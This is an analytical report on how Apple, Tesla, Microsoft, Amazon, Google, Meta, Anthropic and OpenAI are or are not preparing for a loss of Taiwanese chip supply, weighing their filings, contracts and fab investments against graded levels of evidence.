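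In its next annual report, filed on 3 November 2026, Apple greatly expanded its warnings about AI agents and told investors that the memory shortage could get worse, according to 每经网's *苹果发出警告* (2026). Most memory comes from South Korea, so Apple already has a serious supply problem that has little to do with Taiwan.

Shareholders can press a company to disclose more than its standard warnings. An investor with enough shares can propose, for instance, that the company report on its dependence on Taiwan. The board usually answers in the proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on. In its *Proxy Statement* for the February 2026 annual meeting, Apple also invited shareholders to send questions in advance. General searches, which did not cover the full text of proxy statements, found no reply from the board of Apple, Tesla or any other large chip buyer that describes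 planning for the loss of Taiwan. Even a detailed reply would only be a claim, the second level of evidence, from a board that wants shareholders to vote as it recommends.

### Apple's pledge and its Arizona chips

Cook made the $100 billion pledge at the White House in the summer of 2025. Apple (2026) reported revenue of $479 billion for the fiscal year ending in September 2026, so the pledge equals about a fifth of one year's sales. But Mickle doesn't say how much of it will pay for chips, and the money could go to many things that wouldn't help in a blockade.

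Apple's older orders are better evidence of preparation for a Taiwan crisis. They helped justify the first three Arizona plants, which TSMC was planning by 2022, even though customers expected the chips to cost more than Taiwanese ones and to be a generation behind. The United States had no special tariff on Taiwanese chips at the time, so neither price nor tariffs can explain the orders.

Fear for Taiwan is one possible explanation. Apple may also have wanted to please the Biden administration, or to support TSMC, which needed customers before it could build. The pandemic chip shortage was a reason to want new plants anywhere. Nobody has said publicly which reason mattered most. But Apple accepted a real cost without a tariff threat, which makes this stronger evidence that it was worried about Taiwan than its later pledge, made while Trump was threatening tariffs on chips.

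Even if TSMC could package the chips in Arizona, the orders still wouldn't meet Apple's needs during a long cut-off, because Apple shares the plants with Nvidia and others. *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* cites estimates that TSMC's American investments could shift only about 15% of production by 2030. Its author, Zuhair, argues that chip buyers could not get the same capacity from Arizona and would have to accept lower volumes. Apple would then have to choose which products to keep making. The Arizona plants might supply processors for its older phones and tablets, but not for its newest models.

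Zuhair credits the buyers with persuading TSMC to spread its production around the world. Mickle's reporting suggests they deserve less credit, because officials in two administrations were pressing both TSMC and its customers.

### Apple and Intel

Ordering chips from Intel would do more to reduce Apple's dependence on TSMC. After the US government took its stake in Intel in 2025, Apple began holding all-day engineering meetings to evaluate Intel's manufacturing, three people told Mickle. By June 2026, Intel had begun production on 18A-P, its most advanced process, and Apple had reportedly signed a preliminary agreement with Intel, according to MacDailyNews' *Intel launches production of advanced 18A-P chip node* (2026).

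On 18 June, Trump wrote on Truth Social that Apple had agreed to design and build chips with Intel in the United States. James (2026) reported in *Trump says Apple has agreed to 'build' chips with Intel* that Intel's share price jumped, but neither company confirmed the deal. Trump was not a neutral source, because the government's stake in Intel was more likely to pay off if the company found large customers.

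*Apple and Intel will work together to manufacture chips in the US* (Gangwar, 2026) noted that it was also unclear which chips Intel would make. Without TSMC, Apple could keep selling a current iPhone if Intel made its main processor and Apple had the other parts, but it could not finish a phone if Intel made only a minor chip.

*Apple And Intel Chip Partnership Makes Strategic Sense* (Prior, 2026) reported that analysts thought meaningful production was years away. *인텔 "1.8나노급 18A-P 공정, 외부 고객사 확보"* (권, 2026) reported that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors in Austin in November that Intel had its first outside customer for its 18A-P process, with full-scale use to begin in 2027. If that customer is Apple, it has moved from talks to an order but has not yet received any chips.

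The reported reasons for the Intel plan are about chip supply and have little to do with an attack on Taiwan. Gangwar writes that Apple is looking for other foundries because demand from AI companies has strained TSMC's capacity. Apple now competes with Nvidia and other AI chip companies for the same production lines, according to The News International's *Trump says Apple will make chips with Intel in the US* (2026). Oreskovic's *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* (2026) reports that in July Apple was facing severe shortages of iPhones and Macs, and Cook warned of a "100-year flood" in memory prices on his last earnings call as chief executive.

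Apple had warned of a similar danger in its 2025 annual report, saying that suppliers might concentrate on common components instead of ones customised for Apple. A company facing that risk would want a second foundry even if China gave up its claim to Taiwan.

Apple's plan to use Intel followed pressure from the White House during negotiations over chip tariffs, according to iClarified's *Apple's Plan to Use Intel for Chip Production* (2026), which summarises another outlet's reporting. Shortages and political pressure could both have contributed, since an executive who already needs more capacity is easier to persuade.

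### Tesla's contract with Samsung

In July 2025, Samsung signed a contract that it valued at about $16.5 billion through 2033 to make chips for Tesla at its plant in Taylor, Texas. Tesla was the plant's first customer, after the Biden administration had spent years trying to find one.

Musk pursued the contract after leaving Trump's administration, and three people familiar with the deal told Mickle that he did so because he feared an attack on Taiwan. In a later call with Wall Street analysts, Musk said people might be "underweighting some of the geopolitical risks" that would be a major factor in a few years. The remark fits the three people's account, though the sentence Mickle quotes doesn't mention Taiwan, and by then Musk had a contract to justify to investors. There is no such direct testimony about the motive of any other large buyer.

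The contract's Texas location makes sense for someone worried about a war. Samsung's plants in South Korea would be enough if only Taiwan were cut off, but a wider war could also stop much of South Korea's output, as Bloomberg's economists assume. A plant in Texas would be much safer. Texas is also the better choice for a company that wants to avoid tariffs, so the location alone doesn't show why it was chosen.

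To reach the fifth level of evidence, Tesla would also need packaging and testing outside Taiwan. Tesla should find this easier to arrange than Nvidia would for its AI chips, because a car's computer doesn't usually need stacked memory.

Even then, Tesla would have secured only some of the chips it needs. According to Mickle, Taiwan makes about a third of the basic chips used in products such as cars, tractors and phone towers, and more than half of the memory chips for cars. During the pandemic, carmakers halted production lines for lack of cheap parts. Tesla could have plenty of processors made in Texas and still be unable to finish a car without a controller that costs a few dollars. Its stocks of those parts would matter at least as much as its Samsung contract, but they get much less attention.

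### Terafab

Musk also wants his companies to make their own chips. Tesla and SpaceX, his rocket company, are jointly investing $16.8 billion in Terafab, a chip complex in Grimes County, Texas, according to *Elon Musk's Vision* (Kachru, 2026). This investment is separate from the Samsung contract, which is for a similar amount. The state of Texas is contributing $30 million.

Kachru describes Terafab as a response to the global chip shortage, and says the uses for its chips include Tesla's robots and SpaceX's planned data centres in orbit. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) describes it as a way to secure computing power for Tesla, SpaceX and Musk's AI company, xAI. Musk's companies would face that shortage even if Taiwan stayed at peace. Terafab would still protect them in a blockade once it was running, but the Samsung contract is stronger evidence that Musk is spending money because of Taiwan.

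Terafab was still a building site in late September 2026. Builders had poured concrete foundations and prepared steel reinforcement for the next sections, and were clearing more land, according to Jin (2026), in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* gives the planned manufacturing space as 100 million square feet. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) reports a target of 2027 for test chips and a possible expansion costing $119 billion.

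Musk aims to begin volume production in 2028, a schedule he called "very aggressive", according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production* (2026). The eventual goal is to produce enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States.

Terafab is likely to face delays. Even TSMC needs two to three years to build a fab, and neither Tesla nor SpaceX has ever run a plant that makes advanced processors. The initial budget also looks small for the project's goals, since TSMC committed more than $50 billion to its second and third Arizona plants, or over $25 billion each. If China blockaded Taiwan in 2027, Terafab could supply at most some test chips.

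### Taiwan, price, capacity and tariffs

One way to test a company's motive is to ask whether its purchase would have made sense if Taiwan were safe. Tesla's contract with Samsung might well have made sense anyway. Samsung had an expensive plant with no customers, so Tesla was in a strong position to negotiate on price. Tesla could also get capacity without competing with Nvidia and Apple for TSMC's production lines. Trump's tariffs of April 2025 excluded semiconductors, but his administration planned to set separate rates for them. Musk had just left that administration and had good reason to take the threat seriously.

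But other companies had the same incentives and were slower to commit to Samsung's Texas plant. Much of the industry doubted that Samsung could catch up with TSMC, and Tesla accepted that risk. Musk's concern about Taiwan could explain the difference. Tesla may also have been more willing because Samsung had already made earlier self-driving chips for it, and because a carmaker can tolerate a slightly less advanced processor more easily than a company selling AI chips or premium phones.

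Tesla is the clearest public example of a buyer spending money because of the risk of a Taiwan crisis, but the evidence comes from three unnamed people and one general remark. That risk was probably one reason for the purchase, which also made commercial sense. The contract doesn't show that Tesla has the rest of a contingency plan, such as triggers for action, stocks of other parts or rules for rationing chips among its cars, robots and data centres.

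By the same test, Apple's Intel plan would make sense without any danger to Taiwan, since the shortage and the White House's pressure are enough to explain it. Apple's managers can also plan for tariffs more easily than for a blockade, because they can calculate what tariffs cost but can only guess a blockade's date, length and likelihood. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, tariff refunds alone added about one percentage point to Apple's gross margin, or roughly $1.1 billion on revenue of $114.5 billion.

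Apple's early Arizona commitments are harder to explain without concern about Taiwan. Those orders put Apple at the fourth level of evidence, and Tesla's contract with Samsung puts Tesla there too. Tesla's motive is better documented, but Apple has been buying American-made chips for longer. Neither company reaches the fifth level, Apple because of packaging and volume, and Tesla because it has yet to show that Samsung can deliver.

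## Cloud providers: Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta

Unlike Apple and the chip designers, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta are not known to have heard the CIA's warning in 2023. They mostly buy servers with the chips already inside, so they can be several suppliers removed from a fab in Taiwan.

For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Google's parent company Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Some of these plans have grown during the year. Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion in February, and Meta (2026) expected to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion in January. Meta's new upper figure equals 72% of its 2025 revenue. The money pays for land, buildings and power equipment as well as servers, but a data centre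 earns no revenue until its servers are installed.

In a Taiwan crisis, these companies would have to protect their employees on the island and keep services running for customers there. They would also have to manage everywhere else without the new servers they had planned to install.

### What the companies tell investors

In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft warns that there are "few qualified suppliers" for certain server components, that critical data-centre components are in short supply, and that suppliers may need several years to expand. It lists geopolitical tensions and instability in regions that matter to its supply chains among the possible causes of disruption. Its examples of armed conflict are Ukraine and the Middle East.

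Alphabet gives similar warnings in its annual report for 2025. Only a few qualified suppliers make the servers and network equipment for its data centres, particularly specialised AI chips. If Alphabet couldn't secure enough capacity, it would be less able to train its models and serve its cloud customers. Those two uses would compete for scarce servers in a crisis, but Alphabet doesn't tell investors which it would prioritise.

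Amazon tells investors that it relies on a limited group of semiconductor suppliers, including for the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run AI. According to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2025 accounts, it generally has no long-term contracts to guarantee supply, and no vendor accounted for 10% or more of its purchases. The 10% figure reveals little about Amazon's dependence on chip suppliers, because its purchases also include goods for its shops. A chip supplier could be well below 10% and still be impossible to replace. When Amazon buys a server with Nvidia chips, TSMC may not appear among its vendors.

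Meta comes closest to describing the danger. It warns that a few companies make certain equipment for its data centres, often with large operations "in a single region such as Asia", and that an international conflict could stop them from producing it.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Warning about supply | Conflicts or regions named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Few qualified suppliers for some server components | Ukraine and the Middle East |
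| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Few qualified suppliers of specialised AI chips | Ukraine and the Middle East |
| Amazon | About $220 billion | A limited group of semiconductor suppliers | Conflicts involving China |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | A few manufacturers, often concentrated in one region | Asia |

None of these passages mentions Taiwan. Read strictly, they don't meet even the first level of evidence, which Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm all meet. The cloud providers' lawyers may consider the general wording sufficient, and an informed investor can infer that Meta means Taiwan when it refers to Asia.

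### Sites and staff in Taiwan

*Big Tech in Taiwan* (Bresnick, 2025) is the most detailed public account of these companies' presence on the island. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined what 17 American technology companies had at stake in Taiwan and how that might affect their behaviour in a crisis. All 17 had helped Ukraine after Russia invaded in 2022. They included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Meta.

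Bresnick combined several rough measures. He took each company's new investments in Taiwan since 2003 from a Financial Times database of foreign projects, then added supplier lists, news reports and company statements about data centres and research sites. Few companies publish how many people they employ in Taiwan, so he counted the jobs they were advertising there in June 2025.

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
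|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated new investment, 2003–2024 | $1.39 billion | $281 million | $261 million |
| Investment projects | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Research and development investments | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Data centre | In Changhua County | Recently opened | Opened in June 2025 |
| Jobs advertised, June 2025 | 195 | 11 | 68 |

Google had the largest presence in Taiwan of the 17 companies. A Google executive said in 2024 that the company had "thousands" of employees there, 20 times as many as a decade earlier, and that the island was its largest centre for hardware research outside the United States. Microsoft expected 48 employees and contractors to work at its Taiwanese data centre by the end of 2026, in addition to the staff at its research sites.

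In a crisis, Microsoft could evacuate its data-centre crew on one small aircraft. Google would have to decide what to do for thousands of people from more than 30 countries, and its Taiwanese employees might not want to leave their families. Even if those who stayed were safe, Google could lose much of its work on phones and other devices.

The investment figures are less reliable. Google's total includes an estimated $380 million for two data centres, in Tainan and Douliu, that don't appear to be operating. The totals for Microsoft and Amazon leave out their new data centres, which were missing from the database. Amazon said in 2024 that it would invest billions of dollars in cloud infrastructure in Taiwan, so the real gap between its commitment and Google's may be smaller than the gap in the table.

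These sums are small for companies of this size. At the upper end of its plan for 2026, Alphabet would spend $1.39 billion about every two and a half days. Bresnick also compared each company's single Taiwanese site with its worldwide total in June 2025, which was 259 data centres for Amazon, 80 for Microsoft and 35 for Google. The exact shares are unreliable because he sometimes counts a group of buildings as one data centre. Microsoft told investors it had added 88 data centres in the following year alone, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of its earnings call. Still, Taiwan is a small part of each network by any plausible count.

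Bresnick concludes that these companies keep expanding in Taiwan because it makes commercial sense, and that a conflict there wouldn't threaten their existence. That judgement doesn't cover their reliance on Taiwanese chips, which his study did not set out to map. He nonetheless calls dependence on semiconductors and exposure to supply shocks the most acute hazards.

Amazon's and Microsoft's supplier lists don't show how much their cloud businesses depend on Taiwan. Amazon listed 41 suppliers in Taiwan out of 2,296, or 1.8%, but the list covers Amazon-branded products, so that share doesn't measure the company's overall dependence on Taiwan. About a third of Microsoft's 100 largest production suppliers have their headquarters in Taiwan or belong to Taiwanese groups, but that list covers hardware that Microsoft sells, and many of the suppliers probably make their goods in China or elsewhere.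 Google publishes no comparable list.

### Pressure from China

Bresnick's study follows *Which Ties Will Bind?*, a 2024 CSET study that measured the same companies' ties to China. None of the companies had much business in Russia, so they had little to lose there by helping Ukraine, but many have far more to lose in China. About 32% of Amazon's suppliers were in China, and a Microsoft research organisation based there had produced over 9% of the company's conference papers in fields such as AI. A year later, Bresnick found that Google was the only one of the large companies with a stronger presence in Taiwan than in China.

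China could use these ties to pressure a company during a crisis, for example by threatening Amazon's suppliers if Amazon kept providing services to Taiwan's government. Such threats would also hurt China, since driving these companies out would eliminate jobs and cut its researchers' links with foreign scientists. CSET nevertheless warned Taiwan not to assume that the companies would help it as they had helped Ukraine.

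Taiwan's government already takes such ties into account. It reportedly chose not to contract for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, because of Elon Musk's links to China. By mid-2025 it was reportedly in talks with Amazon about a similar service, although CSET considered Amazon one of the companies more vulnerable to Chinese pressure.

Bresnick cautions that the data is incomplete, that none of the companies publishes its revenue in Taiwan, and that public opinion or a company's values could outweigh its business interests. He considers it "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how ties to a country affect a company's decisions. His study measures what the companies could lose but contains almost no evidence of what they have done to prepare.

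Even so, it identifies a decision that any cloud provider should plan for. During a quarantine, Beijing and Washington could make incompatible demands within hours of each other, while the company still had employees in both China and Taiwan. Someone would need the authority to choose between those demands, and the company should consider that choice before a crisis, while it has time to do so properly.

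### Keeping services running in Taiwan

Protecting services on the island is the more familiar problem. Cloud providers routinely spread their computers over several buildings so that a fire or power failure in one doesn't stop a service. Amazon has three groups of data centres, called availability zones, in Taiwan. They would help less in a long blockade, because all three depend on the island's fuel imports.

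A customer could keep working from another country if it had already copied its data there and could still connect. Google has invested in four undersea cables linking Taiwan to other countries, but a blockading navy could cut them. Microsoft's Taiwanese customers include government agencies, hospitals and banks, which may have legal or political reasons to keep their data in Taiwan. Getting permission to move it may be the hardest part of their planning.

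Amazon and Microsoft helped Ukraine protect its government data during the war. Ukraine was a customer, but the same skills would protect the companies' own services in Taiwan.

The companies' public statements about continuity mostly concern this kind of problem. Microsoft says that moving customers to the cloud makes strong business continuity plans more important, and that it may use tabletop simulations to test its cybersecurity programme. It describes no other kind of exercise there, and losing a supplier would test the company very differently from a hacking attack. Alphabet and Amazon admit that their systems are not fully redundant. Alphabet adds that disaster recovery planning can't account for everything.

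### Replacing servers that stop arriving

Much less is publicly known about the supply of servers. If it stopped, the first effect would be that capacity stopped growing. Microsoft, for example, told investors in the summer of 2026 that it was on track to roughly double its total capacity in two years. At a steady rate, that means growth of about 19% every six months, or 41% a year.

2^(0.5 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.19 and 2^(1 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.41

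If no new hardware arrived, Microsoft would have about 16% less capacity than planned after six months (1 − 1 ÷ 1.19) and 29% less after a year. The actual shortfall would be smaller at first, because some servers would already be on their way or waiting for installation, and would grow later as old equipment failed. A company that has promised its future capacity to customers could therefore be in difficulty long before it had to switch anything off.

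Over the year to June 2026, Microsoft also cut the time between the delivery of new GPUs and their first use by nearly 50% in its largest regions. Faster installation leaves fewer uninstalled servers to draw on if deliveries stop. Idle GPUs earn nothing, so Microsoft has a commercial incentive to keep any stock of new ones as small as possible, though it may still have a reserve of spare parts.

Long-term contracts would give only limited protection. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in Meta's report for the quarter to March 2026, lists $237.67 billion in non-cancellable commitments, mostly for computing capacity rented from other companies and for Meta's own servers, networks and data centres. Meta would have a useful claim on rented computers that are already running, but a supplier that has yet to install them would need the same Taiwanese chips as everyone else.

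Meta had committed a further $182.88 billion to leases that had not yet begun, covering data centres and some network equipment. In a long cut-off, it might have to pay rent on buildings it couldn't fill, much as Nvidia might have to pay for memory it couldn't use. The contracts may let Meta delay or cancel some payments, but the totals don't show whether they do.

A company could reduce these risks by asking its suppliers to make servers and their parts outside Taiwan. Microsoft claims something similar only for its devices, such as Surface computers. It says it has taken steps to make their supply chain more resilient, including the ability to move production elsewhere. That claim reaches the second level of evidence. In the next paragraph, Microsoft warns that certain server components have few suppliers, but it doesn't claim to have taken such steps for them. Even for devices, moving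 a laptop's final assembly wouldn't replace a processor from TSMC.

The explicit request in Bresnick's study came from Tesla, which reportedly told its Taiwanese suppliers to move production off the island. Bresnick doesn't give Tesla's reason, but he writes that friction between Beijing, Taipei and Washington has led companies to move supply chains and employees out of Taiwan. He records no similar instruction from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. This is weak evidence that they never gave one, because he was mapping their presence rather than their dealings with server makers, and such requests usually stay private.

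The companies also have less reason than Nvidia to demand American-made chips. The US tariff of January 2026 exempts chips for American data centres, so the pressure that helped persuade Nvidia to buy chips made in Arizona barely affects its largest customers. If Washington ended the exemption, cost alone might lead a cloud provider to ask where its chips were made.

### Chips of their own

All four companies design some of their own chips. Google has its tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon has an AI chip called Trainium and a general processor called Graviton. Meta has used its own chips mainly to rank and recommend content, but plans to develop some that can train AI models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026).

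These chips give a company more bargaining power with Nvidia and a second option if Nvidia's products run short. They don't help if Taiwan stops exporting, because TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's AI chips as well as Nvidia's. The same would be true of any chip that TSMC made for Microsoft or Meta. A company that designs its own chips still depends on the fab and the packaging plant. Alphabet partly acknowledges this dependence, telling investors that competition for manufacturing capacity affects its TPUs as well as GPUs.

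Buying from a second chip designer has the same weakness. In February 2026, Meta agreed to install AMD-based equipment over five years that will use six gigawatts of power in total. AMD's Lisa Su put the price at "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026), so the deal is worth at least $60 billion. It protects Meta if Nvidia raises prices or favours other customers, but a blockade would interrupt both suppliers because AMD also relies on TSMC.

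A second foundry would make more difference, and two of the companies have taken steps towards one. In February 2024 Microsoft said it planned to have Intel make a Microsoft-designed chip, but didn't say which. That September Intel and Amazon announced that Intel would make a chip to carry data between the processors in Amazon's AI systems. Both plans use Intel's 18A process, which is more advanced than the one at TSMC's first Arizona plant. They also give Microsoft's and Amazon's engineers practice with another manufacturer, which is the slowest part of setting up a second source.

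However, neither announcement promised an AI processor in large volumes. Amazon's Intel chip would only connect AI processors, so Amazon would still need Trainium or Nvidia chips from TSMC. Microsoft's order could matter more if the unnamed chip is an AI processor, but Microsoft would still need Intel to make it in quantity and someone outside Taiwan to package it with memory.

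## AI labs: Anthropic and OpenAI

AI labs rent most of their computing power, so they are another step removed from the fabs in Taiwan. A lab has no finished chips to fly off the island and no production to move. If new chips stopped arriving, it would depend on its rights to computers already running and on how well it divided them up.

Most of the public evidence comes from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed on 26 October before its initial public offering. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has postponed its offering until 2027, according to CNN reporting cited by 翁 (2026) in *Anthropic遞交IPO上市申請 文件指晶片集中台灣具重大風險*. Investors may not see an equivalent document from OpenAI before then.

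### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic describes the danger more explicitly than Apple or the cloud providers do. According to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026), Anthropic warns that tensions in the Taiwan Strait could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years. The company lists military conflict, a blockade, tariffs, trade restrictions and economic coercion as possible causes.

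The filing also covers problems unrelated to China. 三立新聞網's *Anthropic力拚11月底掛牌 示警先進晶片高度集中台灣恐衝擊營運* mentions earthquakes and a lack of spare manufacturing capacity, and 翁 adds a shortage of high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and the United States. Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* that a few companies, mainly East Asian, supply the chips and memory that much of Anthropic's computing power relies on.

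A disruption lasting years fits an invasion, or an attack that wrecks the fabs, and no affordable stock of chips would cover it.

Anthropic's frankness is weak evidence that it worries about Taiwan more than Microsoft or Meta does. The filing was for its first sale of shares to the public, so its lawyers had good reason to mention every material risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the other warnings cover the Pentagon and the reputation of Dario Amodei, the chief executive. The list is so long that outsiders can't tell which risks the managers spend time on.

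Zhou lists seven groups of China-related disclosures in the filing. None includes a measure against the loss of Taiwan, such as a second foundry, reserve servers or a plan for which customers to serve first. Anthropic may still have such measures, since companies have reason to leave them out of their risk factors. The warning reaches only the first level of evidence, and Anthropic's contracts are more informative.

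### Where Anthropic's computing power comes from

凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书自曝五大风险* (2026) lists Anthropic's largest commitments from the October filing. The table adds each supplier's main AI chips and the other users who might want the same computers in a shortage.

| Supplier | Commitment | Main AI chips | Who else might want the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $114 billion, to 2033 | Google's TPUs | Google's own models, other cloud customers |
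| Amazon | $110 billion, to 2036 | Amazon's Trainium | Amazon's own services, other cloud customers |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion, to 2033 | Nvidia's | Microsoft's own products, OpenAI and other customers |
| Broadcom | $161 billion, a five-year lease | TPUs, which Broadcom helps Google design | Probably nobody, once Anthropic has them |
| SpaceX | $121 billion, with a right to cancel at 90 days' notice | Nvidia's | SpaceX's own AI business, xAI |

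If Taiwan stopped exporting, the computers already in American data centres would keep running, whoever owned them. None of the five suppliers could keep adding new ones for long, because TSMC makes all of these chips, mostly in Taiwan.

Most of the computing power Anthropic has agreed to buy probably doesn't exist yet. Its amended filing in early November listed $895.4 billion in total computing commitments, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so its operating costs were about $17.6 billion. Even if it had spent all of that on computing, the commitments would equal nearly 13 years of spending at that rate.

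895.4 ÷ (17.6 × 4) ≈ 12.7 years

The five contracts in the table end sooner than that, several of them much sooner. Anthropic must therefore expect far more computing power than it uses now, and its suppliers would need new chips to provide it.

The first four commitments add up to about $430 billion, which Anthropic must pay regardless of how much of the computing power it uses. But the contracts may well excuse it from paying for computers that a supplier never installs, which would limit what it owes in a blockade. They probably also give it a firm claim on the machines that are already running, which is the closest thing a lab has to an inventory.

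The Broadcom lease might give Anthropic the best protection of the five. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell AI services that compete with Anthropic's, so in a shortage they might favour their own. If Anthropic leases the hardware directly, none of them decides who gets to use it. But the lease protects Anthropic's access only to chips that Broadcom has already delivered.

Broadcom planned to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to expand its computing power, as part of a larger package for TPUs and other AI hardware (方, 2026, *AI 大廠 Anthropic 籌備上市 示警政府監管恐波及企業合作*). Broadcom has no advanced fabs and relies on TSMC, so a blockade would cut its income when Anthropic might need the loan.

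### Many contracts, one foundry

Anthropic can train and run its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, which is unusual among AI labs. This protects it well against problems at one supplier, such as a design flaw, a late data centre or a decision to favour another customer, but much less against the loss of Taiwan's chip production.

A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose each of five suppliers has a 10% chance of failing to deliver in a given year, for unrelated reasons. All five would fail together only once in 100,000 years (0.1⁵). Now suppose they all use one foundry, which has a 3% chance of stopping production in a given year. The chance that all five fail is then about 3%, and adding a sixth supplier would reduce it only if that supplier used a different foundry.

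22V Research (2026) estimates that Nvidia's share of Anthropic's computing fleet will peak in 2027, and that custom processors from Broadcom will make up more than 70% of the fleet by the end of the decade. If so, Anthropic would rely less on Nvidia but about as much as before on TSMC.

Using several kinds of chip would still help after a crisis began. Nvidia, Google and Amazon would each have some finished hardware outside Taiwan, and Anthropic could use whatever it could get from any of them. A lab whose software ran only on Nvidia's chips would have fewer sources of supply.

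Anthropic has reportedly also talked to Samsung about a custom chip. Samsung has fabs in South Korea and Texas, makes high-bandwidth memory and does its own advanced packaging, so it could in principle produce a complete AI chip without Taiwan. None of the suppliers in the table can do that today. The talks don't commit either company to anything, and the chip would be years away. They reach the second level of evidence at most until Anthropic orders a particular chip from a particular plant. Anthropic's reported interest in Samsung may also have more to do with the chip shortage than with fear of a blockade.

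Anthropic's investors depend on Taiwan as well. TSMC, Nvidia and Microsoft were among seven technology companies due to buy $26 billion of its shares privately, according to 三立新聞網's *【美股盤前】Anthropic招股文件出包！最快今路演 私募陣容驚見台積電*. TSMC's part was nearly $500 million, according to Ripple's *台積電投資近5億美元 取得Anthropic股權*. The stake may make TSMC more attentive to Anthropic's needs while TSMC's fabs are running. In a blockade, TSMC would itself need cash, and shares in Nvidia and Microsoft would probably fall.

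The public share sale gave Anthropic a financial reserve, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to 三立新聞網's *Anthropic上市首日狂飆34％！募資813億美元寫全球IPO新紀錄*. Some of that would have gone to existing shareholders, who were also selling. With the private sale, the total is about $107 billion, or 12% of Anthropic's computing commitments.

In a cut-off, that money would be most useful for buying time on other companies' computers. Anthropic bought such time in the third quarter, when it spent about $5 billion on short-term computing contracts, equal to 29% of its revenue, and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss. It found the extra capacity quickly, but this was in an ordinary quarter, with new servers arriving all the time. After a blockade began, every lab would be bidding for a fixed number of machines, and many owners would refuse to sell.

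### SpaceX as a supplier and a rival

SpaceX's contract with Anthropic first became public in SpaceX's prospectus. It was then worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. At that rate, $121 billion would pay for about eight years, so either the contract is a long one or the companies have enlarged it since.

In normal times, the 90-day cancellation right lets Anthropic leave if it finds something cheaper. If SpaceX has the same right, the contract would be much less useful to Anthropic in a long crisis. SpaceX owns xAI, which trains its own models and competes with Anthropic. SpaceX rents out capacity now because it has more than xAI needs or because the price is good. If no new chips were coming, SpaceX might prefer to give the machines back to xAI, and Anthropic would have three months to replace them.

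SpaceX has an advantage over Anthropic because it owns the data centres and decides who uses them. But it is no better placed to get new chips, since Terafab, the chip plant it is building with Tesla, won't produce in volume before 2028 even on Elon Musk's schedule.

### OpenAI's deals, lobbying and public remarks

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has spread its purchases across several suppliers. In September and October 2025 it announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware, 6 gigawatts of AMD hardware, and 10 gigawatts of chips that it would design with Broadcom. The plans total at least 26 gigawatts, all dependent on TSMC. Reuters had reported in February 2025 that TSMC would make OpenAI's own chip.

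Also in October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for memory from South Korea. If China blockaded only Taiwan, that memory could keep arriving, but OpenAI, like Nvidia, would have no new processors to attach it to.

OpenAI's clearest step towards American production is an agreement with Foxconn, announced in November 2025. The companies said they would design server racks together and that Foxconn would make cabling, cooling and power equipment for them in the United States. That would move some of the last stages of production, which are the easiest to move, out of Asia. The agreement didn't cover chips or commit OpenAI to buy anything.

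OpenAI has asked the US government for help with the same stages. In an October 2025 letter to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, it proposed extending a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and parts for the power grid. Cheaper American servers would help in a crisis, but American server factories would still stop within weeks if they ran out of processors.

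In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's chipmaking capacity. He wanted more chips than the industry planned to make, and under the reported plan existing chipmakers such as TSMC would run the new plants. New fabs outside Taiwan would also have reduced the risk from a Taiwan crisis, but OpenAI has since bought its chips through Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, as other companies do.

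None of this amounts to a claim that OpenAI has a Taiwan plan, which would be the second level of evidence. The deals are very large, but they pay for growth and do not change its dependence on Taiwan. A prospectus in 2027, written on lawyers' advice, would probably raise OpenAI to the first level, as Anthropic's did.

### Dividing up the computers that remain

A lab uses its computers mainly to train new models and to serve customers with existing ones. It can expand both while new chips arrive every month, but if deliveries stopped, it could expand one only by taking computers away from the other.

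If deliveries of new computers stopped, Anthropic is growing so fast that customer demand would soon leave it with too few for its other work. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% higher in the third, according to 凤凰网. If Anthropic used half its computers for customers when deliveries stopped, and customers' needs kept growing at that rate, serving them would take 73% of its computers after one quarter and more than it had after two.

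0.5 × 1.47² ≈ 1.08

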